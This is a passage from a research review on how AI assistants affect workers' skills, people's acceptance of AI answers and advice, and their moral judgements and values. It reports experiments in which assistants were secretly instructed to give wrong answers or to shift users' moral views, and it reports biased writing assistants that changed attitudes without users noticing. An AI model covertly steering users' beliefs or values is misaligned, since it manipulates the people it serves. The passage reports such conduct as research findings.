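Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2026) measured how people felt about their work and their own ability. In their experiment, 269 people did a writing task suited to their occupation. One group wrote without AI, another wrote a draft and refined it with AI, and a third copied the AI's output. According to HR Dive, copying reduced people's sense of owning the result by 20% compared with writing unaided. It also reduced their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could do such work without AI, and their sense that the work was meaningful, each by 10%. But the people who copied enjoyed the task more and were happier with the result.

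Everyone then did a second task without AI. Those who had copied still felt less confident and found the work less meaningful, while those who had drafted first did not. Penn State reports that the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show how long such feelings last. If they do last, they could add to overreliance even among people who have lost no skill.

### Customer-service workers who kept what they had learned

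The strongest evidence of lasting skill gain comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They had data on 5,172 customer-service chat agents, most of them in the Philippines. The firm gave agents access to an AI system at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. The system suggested replies and had learned from successful conversations, which were often those of the best agents.

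Access to the system raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not get faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. New agents who had the system from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

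NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the system failed unexpectedly, agents who had been using it still performed better without it than agents who had never had it, and better than they had before it was introduced. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) adds that these gains were largest among agents who had used the system for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. If following suggestions had weakened their skills, these agents should have struggled most when it failed.

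The outages were unplanned, so neither agents nor managers could choose when to work without AI, which removes one common source of bias. But the evidence covers only the kinds of problems these agents usually handled. An agent who remembers a good answer to a billing question may be no better at diagnosing a new kind of fault.

### Why some workers learn from AI and others don't

A customer-service agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer responds, and can remember the reply and use it again when another customer asks the same thing. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look in this patient, but the next patient's polyp will be somewhere else. The doctor may get better at recognising unusual polyps but still needs to practise searching the whole bowel. Pasted code can also solve a problem without teaching the programmer anything they could use on the next one, unless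 they work out why it runs.

How much people learn also depends on their starting level. Less skilled agents had much to learn from software trained on their best colleagues, whereas the best agents gained nothing. But being a beginner doesn't guarantee learning. All of Shen and Tamkin's participants were beginners with Trio, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. They also cite work by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but could not keep it up when they lost access. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to a powered exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

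The customer-service agents also had months of similar problems to learn from, while the programmers had half an hour. These explanations fit the results, but they came after the results, and nobody has tested them by varying one factor at a time in the same workplace. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes why such evidence is scarce. Experiments can test what people have learned, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage records cover many more people but don't show what any of them could do without AI. The outages were valuable because they showed how workers performed without AI during ordinary work.

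### Never-skilling in medical training

Medical educators worry most about doctors who start using AI before they have learned to diagnose without it. Never learning a skill in this way is called never-skilling, an idea that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Ke and colleagues (2026) with developing for medical education. A trainee normally learns to diagnose by combining symptoms, test results and the patient's history, committing to an explanation and finding out whether it was right. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* argues that a trainee who gets a finished synthesis from AI skips this effort, and so may never build a reliable mental model of how diseases present. The trainee may also learn the AI's errors as if they were good practice, which is called mis-skilling.

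Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, a finding from research on teaching that guidance which helps a beginner can become useless or even disruptive once the learner has a mental framework of their own. Help should therefore change as a trainee improves, but an assistant that always gives a full answer doesn't make that change. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that experience is uneven. A doctor with twenty years of practice can be a beginner with a rare condition, just as veteran programmers were beginners with Trio, so the risk doesn't end with training.

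The little direct evidence comes from colonoscopy and mostly points against never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with detection software. Six doctors are too few to separate the effect of the software from differences in talent or teaching. Finding polyps is also largely a visual task, and a trainee whose software marks a polyp with a box still has to handle the camera, judge the polyp and remove it. An assistant that writes out a diagnosis replaces more of the reasoning a trainee has to learn. The concern about never-skilling in diagnosis is therefore plausible, but these studies do not test it.

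### How a productivity gain can become a long-run loss

If AI use does wear down a skill, people may still choose it with full knowledge of the cost. Caosun and Aral built a mathematical model to show how. It has one worker with one skill, and someone decides how heavily the worker uses AI. Its variables are:

- u, the intensity of AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (full automation)
- S, the worker's current skill, which is also what they produce without AI
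- S̄, the highest skill the worker can reach
- α, what the AI contributes whoever is using it
- β, how much the AI's contribution depends on the user's skill
- γ, how quickly the benefit shrinks as the worker hands over more, since the easiest tasks go first
- κ, how fast skill grows with practice and fades without it
- δ, the discount rate, or how much less the decision-maker values next year's output than this year's

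Two equations describe what happens:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

change in skill per year = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

In the first equation, the worker's own contribution shrinks as AI use rises, and the AI's contribution is added to it. In the second, skill moves over time towards S̄(1 − u), so a worker who uses AI for half their work ends up with half their potential skill.

For a worked case, suppose the AI helps everyone equally, so that β = 1. Caosun and Aral illustrate this case with γ = 1, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and S̄ = 1. Let α = 1, and let the worker start fully skilled. The level of AI use that maximises discounted output is then:

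u = [α − κS̄/(δ + κ)] / 2γ = (1 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.125

Output jumps from 1 to 1.109 as soon as the worker adopts AI. Skill then declines towards 0.875, and output with AI settles at 0.984, which is 1.6% lower than before adoption. Output takes nearly seven years to fall below its starting level, and at a discount rate of 10% the early gain is worth more than the later loss. With these values, the worker adopts AI and produces less in the long run for any α between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range the tool is not worth using, and above it the tool permanently makes up for the lost skill.

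The outcome is worse when a manager decides how much the worker uses AI. Caosun and Aral assign a discount rate of 0.33 to a manager who expects to stay about three years, and in the same formula that rate more than doubles the worker's AI use.

| | Worker decides (δ = 0.10) | Manager decides (δ = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0.125 | 0.262 |
| Output just after adoption | +10.9% | +19.3% |
| Skill in the long run | −12.5% | −26.2% |
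| Output in the long run | −1.6% | −6.9% |
| Time until output falls below the starting level | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Discounted lifetime output, at the worker's own rate | +1.6% | −0.3% |

The manager leaves before output falls below its starting level. The worker would have come out slightly ahead if the choice had been theirs, but instead ends up slightly worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. Workers also fall into it if they value their skill for reasons the employer ignores, such as being able to change jobs or understand things for themselves.

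In the model, people who control their own AI use never fall into the trap, because they could always have chosen not to use it. Most users of personal assistants have this control, but the result also assumes that they know how fast their skill will fade and give the future as much weight as they would later want to. The Turkish students who didn't realise they had learned less would fail the first of these conditions. Caosun and Aral note that a worker chasing a promotion can be the impatient one.

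Workers' skills can also diverge in the model. If the tool mostly replaces skill (β is well below 1), less skilled workers use it more, lose skill and then use it even more, while experts use it little and keep improving. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, where potential skill is 5, workers who start with a skill level below about 1.67 end up with none, and those who start above it reach their full potential.

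Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model assumes AI use always reduces the skill a person builds. It therefore doesn't cover the customer-service agents, who learned from the tool, or programmers who lose fluency in one language but get better at designing systems. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates from any workplace. At κ = 0.3, even a worker who handed all their work to AI would lose only about 7% of their skill in three months, whereas the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 21%. If that drop was real, either skill fades much faster in that work or the doctors changed their habits without losing ability. The model uses the same rate for forgetting and relearning, so a fast loss would also mean a fast recovery, which would fit the Norwegian result.

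Other models produce similar results through different mechanisms. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the trap to whole organisations, where managers can see the savings on wages but don't track the expertise they are losing. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), the gain from more AI assistance can disappear even without a conflict between manager and worker, because people reduce their effort while the AI remains unreliable. In either case, employers who track only output would miss the early stages. Caosun and Aral recommend periodically testing workers without AI, much as pilots keep up their ability to fly by hand.

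### When everyone learns less

One person's learning can also help others. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a society in which good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for instance, needs general knowledge of how shares and bonds work, and specific knowledge of how much risk they can bear themselves. People learn both at once by studying the subject, and a little of what they learn adds to the general knowledge everyone shares.

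An AI agent that tells each investor what to buy supplies the specific part. The investor has less reason to study and may well make a better decision today, but then adds less to the shared stock of knowledge that both people and AI systems draw on. In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if the advice is accurate enough and people respond to good advice by sharply cutting their effort. More accurate personal advice can therefore make people worse off in the long run, while better ways of pooling what people learn always help. The MIT Stone Center describes the policy this implies as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to let shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

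*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls that remedy politically infeasible and disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues do address this in an extension of their model. If AI-generated data can partly replace human learning, some general knowledge survives, though the economy can still get stuck at a low level. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, the programming Q&A site. The fall fits the mechanism but doesn't show that programmers know less, since they may be learning the same things elsewhere. The collapse depends above all on how sharply people reduce their own effort when good advice becomes available, which nobody has measured.

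## When people accept an assistant's answer or advice without judging it

What people do with an assistant's answer shows how much effort they still make when good advice is available. Suppose someone unhappy at work asks an assistant how much notice they have to give. They might check their contract before relying on the reply, or write their resignation letter from the reply alone. Or they might ask whether to resign at all, and resign because the assistant recommended it.

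Researchers often don't distinguish between checking an assistant's answer before using it, using it unchecked, and letting the assistant decide. A person who checks the answer still judges it, even if the assistant did most of the work. A person who uses it unchecked takes a chance on its accuracy but still decides what to do with it. A person who lets the assistant decide gives up the choice itself, even if they check the facts. For example, someone can verify every figure about two job offers and still take one only because the assistant picked it. Skipping the check or handing over the choice is overreliance only if the person should have done otherwise. Most experiments record whether people end up with the assistant's answer, which can happen in all three cases.

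### Wrong answers planted in a reasoning test

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test to study answers that people accept without checking. Each problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right one that takes a little work. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

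The researchers put a chat window running on GPT-4o beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, always with a short explanation. About half the answers were wrong. Participants could ask the model as much as they liked or not at all, and typed in their own final answer.

The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no assistant. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they opened it, they followed the assistant's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. The table shows the share of problems people solved in this experiment and the third one, including problems on which they never opened the chat.

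| | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps reasoning while using the tool. Psychologists have long divided thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system because the older framework assumed that all thinking happens inside the human mind (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

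The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because the planted error was the one people tend to make anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%. If wrong answers did harm only when people opened the chat, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the problems where they opened it. On that assumption, for every 100 wrong answers people received, they followed about 80, but only about 27 led them to miss a problem they would otherwise have solved.

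Shaw and Nave also infer how people thought from what they typed. When the assistant was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the problem as offloading. Across their three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the assistant's answer but still got the problem wrong. Someone would count as surrendering even if they had checked the assistant's answer by working through the problem themselves and made the same common mistake.

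The confidence results are harder to explain away. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Assistant users who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, which matters because people who feel sure have little reason to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

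### Time limits, rewards and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants 30 seconds per problem. Accuracy without the assistant fell from 46.9% to 32.6% under the time limit. But people with the time limit followed the assistant's wrong answers about as often as those without it (72% and 75% of the time). When they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely than the others to find the right one, and they usually gave another wrong answer.

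The third experiment, with 450 people, came closer to a remedy. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They were therefore telling good answers from bad, not just becoming suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one worked. The feedback may have helped simply by showing people how often this assistant was wrong.

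The improvement was also smaller than the rejection rates suggest, because the reward and feedback made people much better at the problems even without an assistant. Compared with working alone, a wrong answer from the assistant lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group given the reward and feedback, and by about 12 points in the other group. These estimates are rough because each person solved only one problem alone, but they give no sign that wrong answers stopped misleading motivated people.

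Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more affected by its errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were less affected. Trusting the assistant was understandable, since ordinary assistants rarely get such puzzles wrong and nobody had warned participants that this one would. The experiments show what happens when a source people trust makes an error, but they did not measure how often that happens in daily life.

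### Confidence in the assistant and in oneself

People at work usually know more about their task than Shaw and Nave's participants knew about the puzzles, and the result affects them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information) who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week. The workers described 936 examples of using AI in their own jobs, and said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took.

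Campus Technology's *Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that workers with more confidence in the AI applied less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills did more to verify and refine it. The self-confident workers also felt that this took more effort, according to PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools*. They may have checked and refined more because people who know a subject can see what needs fixing. Some workers said they had not thought critically because they could not have improved the output.

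Self-reports can show what people noticed themselves doing and the reasons they give for it. Workers said they checked answers to improve the quality of their work, to avoid trouble such as losing their job, and to build their skills. But a survey can't record errors that workers never noticed, and people who accept answers without thinking may be the least likely to notice them. Each worker also rated both their confidence and their thinking, so a general attitude to AI could have influenced both ratings.

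The survey also does not show cause. Confidence in the AI may lead people to check less, or people may become confident because they seldom check and so seldom find errors. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, which supports the survey's finding about trust. Self-confidence may protect people when it comes from doing a job well without help, but in the experiments, using the assistant raised confidence even when its answers were wrong.

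### Advice on health, careers and relationships

Personal decisions seldom have a known right answer, so in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done after talking to an AI. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered the follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

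Of those who had discussed a personal question, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, since chats about hobbies such as gardening also produce suggestions. The 16-point difference is a better guide than the 75.6% figure to what discussing a personal problem adds. When Luettgau and colleagues grouped people by what they had actually discussed, 73% of those who talked about health and 65% of those who talked about careers followed the advice.

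Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. The researchers also used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advised action was, and found no reliable difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice.

Receiving personal advice reduced well-being temporarily, perhaps because people had spent 20 minutes on something that worried them. At the follow-up, they were doing neither better nor worse than the hobby group. The hobby group was a demanding comparison, because a friendly chat can lift people's mood. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved momentary well-being more than writing about the same topics in a journal. This improvement may not last. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors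 reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI built to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood at first but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Luettgau and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation, so it is unclear whether both of their groups benefited or neither did.

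People who followed the advice may also have judged it first, since 20 minutes is enough time to object, rule out options and ask for others. Nearly all the advice was sound. Reviewers judged that 0.09% of the assistant's messages might have been harmful, and a filter had replaced those before anyone saw them. The trial therefore shows that people act on reasonable advice from an assistant, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice.

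Willingness to take advice may also grow with use. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial at Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships every day, and they reported taking slightly more of its advice from one day to the next. On the last day, participants judged an assistant's suggestions for new uses of a household item, some of them impossible. They believed part of their bonus depended on choosing plausible ones. Those whose assistant had used personal information about them accepted no more impossible suggestions than the rest. But nobody took this test on the first day, so the results can't show whether five days of advice had made everyone less critical.

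### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines what people respond to in advice about everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. Participants read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, that favoured either keeping the promise or taking the higher offer. They then marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do.

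In the first study, of 189 people, those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read the generous advice. The effect was the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher, though people rated the philosopher as more reliable. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries also trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice.

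In the second study, 490 people first asked an assistant questions of their own. For half of them, Landes and colleagues had secretly instructed the assistant to be useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this assistant very poorly. But when the useless and good assistants then gave the same advice on a dilemma, the useless one changed people's minds just as much as the good one.

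People who follow an unreliable adviser may still have judged the advice on its merits, since such an adviser can make a sound argument. The third study tested this by giving the recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd reasons. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that advice influenced people without an argument, and suggests that people facing a hard dilemma welcome any way out.

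People therefore do exercise some judgement, but their threshold for accepting advice is low. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if the advice seems good enough. A more generous reading is that anyone told to keep a promise to their uncle can supply the reasons themselves, so spelling them out may add little. Testing people on dilemmas with less familiar arguments would show whether they can use good reasons when they need them.

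### When an assistant's suggestion becomes a lasting belief

A person may follow advice once and forget it, or may go on believing it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, are concerned with the lasting kind. They define belief offloading as using something outside oneself, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. Storing a phone number in a phone also moves mental work elsewhere, but a belief commits a person to acting and reasoning in certain ways. The definition has three conditions:

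- **Uptake:** the person comes to hold the belief partly because of what the AI produced, including how it framed the matter.
- **Formation:** the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief lasts and keeps guiding what the person thinks and does in other situations.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge, in England, who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation, and the newcomer starts shopping there regularly, although their own beliefs might have led them to the cheaper Aldi. In time, other people see them as posh, and they start to see themselves that way too. Guingrich and colleagues argue that beliefs form a network, so a change to a central one can spread to many others. By contrast, someone who asked only which nearby shop offered good quality at a fair price would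 be offloading a search for information.

The account is not entirely consistent, because it requires all three conditions but also treats belief offloading as a matter of degree that can begin before the belief has lasted. The conditions leave out whether the person examined the claim. A patient who learns from an assistant that two medicines interact, confirms it with a pharmacist and avoids the combination for life could meet all three without having done anything wrong. Belief offloading is therefore better understood as describing where a belief came from than as a failure of judgement.

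Nobody has yet measured how often people accept an assistant's answer or advice without judging it. Luettgau and colleagues come closest. Most of their participants acted on what the assistant had told them, but a single follow-up after a few weeks can't show whether a belief spread to other decisions. To test that, researchers would need to return months later and ask people what they believe, why, and whether they remember where the idea came from. If the belief is about what is worth wanting, it also bears on whether people's values are still their own.

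### When deferring is rational

Shaw and Nave say plainly that surrender is not inherently irrational, since a system that judges risks better than its user may deserve deference. Their own figures show how low the bar can be. If the assistant in the first experiment is right a fraction *a* of the time, and people use it as they did there, then:

share solved with the assistant = 0.710a + 0.315(1 − a)

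People working alone averaged 45.8%, and they did better with the assistant once more than about 36% of its answers were right. With half its answers wrong, the assistant still raised the average to about 51%. An assistant that was always right would have raised it only to 71%, because people often didn't ask, so trusting an assistant too little also lowers scores.

The case for deferring to an assistant weakens as the person gets better at the task. In the third experiment, people without a reward solved 49.6% of the problems with the assistant and 42.4% without it. The rewarded group solved 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it, so the same unreliable assistant did not help them. Whether deferring makes sense depends on how well a person would do if they tried the task themselves, which someone who always asks first may not know.

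For personal advice, it is harder to say who is more accurate. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared AI advice with the most popular replies on Reddit and ranked the AI's higher overall. That makes an assistant a better choice than a crowd of strangers, but it is little evidence of how an assistant compares with a friend who knows the person well. The rankings also don't measure how things turned out for people who took the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people followed the AI's advice but ended up no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies.

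Philosophers disagree more sharply about deferring on moral questions. Some hold that if an adviser reliably reaches better moral conclusions, people should defer to it, because what matters is acting well. Others think something is missing when a person believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest said so. Landes and colleagues explain that critics consider such deference inauthentic and think it stunts a person's moral growth. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* similarly argues that engineers and forecasters do well to rely on patterns in past cases, but that moral judgement requires people to do the imaginative work themselves. The objection to deference is strongest when someone has to explain or defend what they did, or will soon face a similar case alone. It is weaker when an adviser points out a consequence the person had missed, because they can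 then see for themselves why it matters.

Danaher accepted that deferring to an assistant can be a reasoned decision until it becomes automatic. For it to remain a decision, people must at least know that they are deferring. Shaw and Nave warn that users may not know when or why they do so. People also need some grounds for trusting the assistant on that kind of question, and must be able to stop trusting it when it gets things wrong. They don't need to be able to redo its work, just as passengers can learn which airlines have poor safety records without knowing how to fly a plane. The participants who took moral advice from an assistant they had just rated as dreadful knew its record but didn't act on it.

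People also need to be able to refuse an assistant's advice. This is hard if they can no longer manage without the assistant, or if they never consult anyone else and so have little to compare its advice with.

Finally, the person has to be able to say what they want the advice to achieve. A patient choosing between two treatments can reasonably accept an assistant's estimate of how often each one works, after checking that it comes from a sound source. But how many months of nausea an extra year of life is worth depends on what the patient cares about. If the assistant just recommends one treatment, it has also made that trade-off, and the patient needs to notice this to make it for themselves.

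## Whether talking to an assistant clarifies or bends what people value

The patient weighing months of nausea against an extra year of life can also ask an assistant for help with that decision. Value articulation means working out and putting into words what one cares about, and how much. Conversation can help, because people often find out what matters to them by answering questions. The patient might realise that she most wants to be well enough to travel to her daughter's wedding. But the assistant chooses which questions to ask and which considerations to mention, and those choices may change her priorities as well as reveal them.

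### How researchers measure value priorities

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals that people hold across situations and rank by importance. Nearly everyone cares about both success and family, so knowing which one a person puts first is more informative. In the current version of his theory, 19 values form a circle in which neighbouring values tend to go together and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The values fall into four groups, two on the personal side of the circle and two on the social side.

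| Group of values | Examples | Side | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences | Personal | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, tradition | Social | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Care for others, fairness | Social | Self-enhancement |

The PVQ-RR, a revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, contains 57 short portraits of people, three for each value. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores show which values each respondent ranks above the others.

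A person's ranking of their values usually changes slowly, over years. The values active in a particular decision change much faster and best predict what the person chooses. Someone who has always put family first may think mostly about their career in the hour after a recruiter calls. A single questionnaire can't separate the lasting ranking from what is on the person's mind that day, and answering questions about values can itself shift the answers. To study how assistants affect values, researchers therefore need repeated measurements and a comparison group that answers the same questions.

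### Assistants that help people think without advising them

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested an assistant that helps people think and leaves the decision to them, which might seem the safest kind. In each of three rounds, their 200 American participants read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote a reply and answered a different third of the PVQ-RR. In every request, someone's own interests conflicted with their obligations to other people. In one, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours from his family, although he paid half their rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

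AI was available only in the second round. Three groups of 50 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. All three models had the same instructions to be a "thinking partner" and not to promote values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation began with the same prewritten question about what was worth weighing, so that participants would not start by revealing a preference for the model to agree with. The fourth group instead read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had compiled from the three models' answers.

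Rahman and colleagues combined the four groups of values into one score:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

The weights reflect the number of portraits in each round. A score of zero means that the personal and social sides matter equally, and all four groups began slightly on the social side. Compared with the group that only read, the ChatGPT group had moved 0.43 points further towards personal focus after the second round, the Claude group 0.38 points and the Gemini group 0.31 points. The effect sizes were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, and all three are unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who rated all three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and changed nothing else would shift by 0.43 points.

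Self-enhancement rose most. Participants' raw ratings of self-transcendence, before the researchers subtracted each participant's average, changed little. After the conversations, people gave more weight to achievement and power but did not report caring much less about others.

By the third round, which had no AI, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. About a third of that narrowing happened because the reading group's score kept drifting towards personal focus. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest remaining effect.

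Participants rated all three models favourably for quality, trustworthiness and likeability, among other things. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities shifted, an amount that could be due to chance. How much a user liked or trusted the assistant was therefore a poor guide to whether the conversation had shifted their priorities.

Even a brief shift in priorities could matter if someone makes a lasting decision before it fades, such as accepting a job. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which side people's advice favoured, so their study can't show whether the shift changed anyone's recommendation. Participants were also advising strangers, with nothing of their own at stake. The finding depends heavily on self-enhancement, which the study measured with only three portraits per round.

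The cause is uncertain too. The groups that talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the group that read, so extra time to think may have produced some of the effect. A group that spent the same time writing down its own thoughts would help separate the effect of time from that of talking to a model. To explain the direction of the shift, Rahman and colleagues point to audits in which commercial models' answers reflected values typical of Western, educated and rich societies, where people give relatively high priority to achievement and independence. People shifted in nearly the same direction around the circle with all three models, which fits a shared bias. But every dilemma also featured someone whose own wishes conflicted with what others needed or expected, and a longer discussion of that person, with a model or a human, might draw attention to those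 wishes.

People also reused words and ideas from their own conversations when they wrote their advice, but different people's advice did not become more alike. The range of ideas in each piece of advice narrowed in the ChatGPT group, compared with the reading group. These participants may have become clearer about what mattered, or they may have stopped considering some of it.

### Assistants that argue for one side

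Rahman's models had no set position. An earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one answer. Their posts, and their opinions in a survey afterwards, leaned towards that answer.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, using biased autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* (Particle.news) reports that views shifted by about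 half a point on a five-point scale, and that they shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. Most of them did not notice the bias or the change in their own view.

Warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference, plausibly because people who knew the tool might be slanted still couldn't tell which of their own thoughts came from it. Rahman and colleagues add that the interactive assistant in this research moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text. This matches their own finding that people who talked to a model moved further than people who read.

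People can change their attitude to a policy without changing their values. Someone can change their mind about the death penalty after learning about wrongful convictions, for example, while caring about justice and safety as much as before. Two other experiments measured moral judgements, which are closer to values.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed them for five minutes each with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After rating the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and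 dogs.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was weaker and inconsistent. People found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing or likeable than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not noticed the persuasion, but it is only indirect evidence.

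The study's design makes the lasting effect hard to judge. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one next time, even without a chatbot, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. To check for this, Teng and colleagues compared the discussed acts with undiscussed ones that had started with equally high or low ratings. Right after the conversations, only the ratings of the discussed acts had moved, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts also drifted down, while the ratings of discussed acts did not change. This narrowed the gap between them, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gap the chatbot caused.

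In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots that reasoned differently about morality. Their 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing someone, and the other favoured whatever led to the best overall outcome. Two weeks after these discussions, participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

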